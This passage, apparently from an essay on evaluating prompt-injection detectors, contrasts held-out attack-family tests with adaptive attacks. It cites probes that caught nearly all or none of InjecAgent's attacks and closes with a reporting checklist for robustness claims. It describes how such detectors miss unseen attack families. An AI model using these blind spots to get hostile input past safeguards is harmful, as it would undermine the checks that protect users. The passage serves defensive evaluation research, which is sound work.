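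Many failures in practice also involve no adaptation. Some attackers copy published prompts, and ordinary traffic changes on its own. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent when that dataset was left out of training. The same kind of probe on a small Qwen model caught none of them, though both probes had looked nearly perfect on randomly held-out rows. Held-out tests with matched harmless controls can also reveal a detector that flags every encoded prompt. An adaptive test that measures only attack success would make such a detector look strong.

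Adaptive tests also have a weakness, because their results depend on the attacker's skill and budget. If one attack fails, a better attacker might still succeed. Held-out tests take fewer resources, and other researchers can repeat them exactly. Fomin calls the two kinds of test complementary, and that seems right. It makes sense to run the held-out test first, since if the defence fails, no adaptive attack is needed to show that it is weak.

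### A reporting checklist

A paper that claims robustness to unseen attacks should report:

- which design from the first table it used, with a claim that matches
- the families, the rule for grouping them, and whether the researchers fixed both before testing
- what training and test still have in common, including requests, templates, sources and any known pretraining data
- which data the researchers used to choose settings, thresholds and seeds
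- the number of held-out families as well as the number of prompts, and a margin of error that treats families as the sample
- recall for each family, with the false positive rate on realistic harmless traffic
- the mean, the minimum and the worst case per input, with the number of attempts allowed
- results on matched harmless controls
- the result of an adaptive attack, or a statement that the researchers did not try one.
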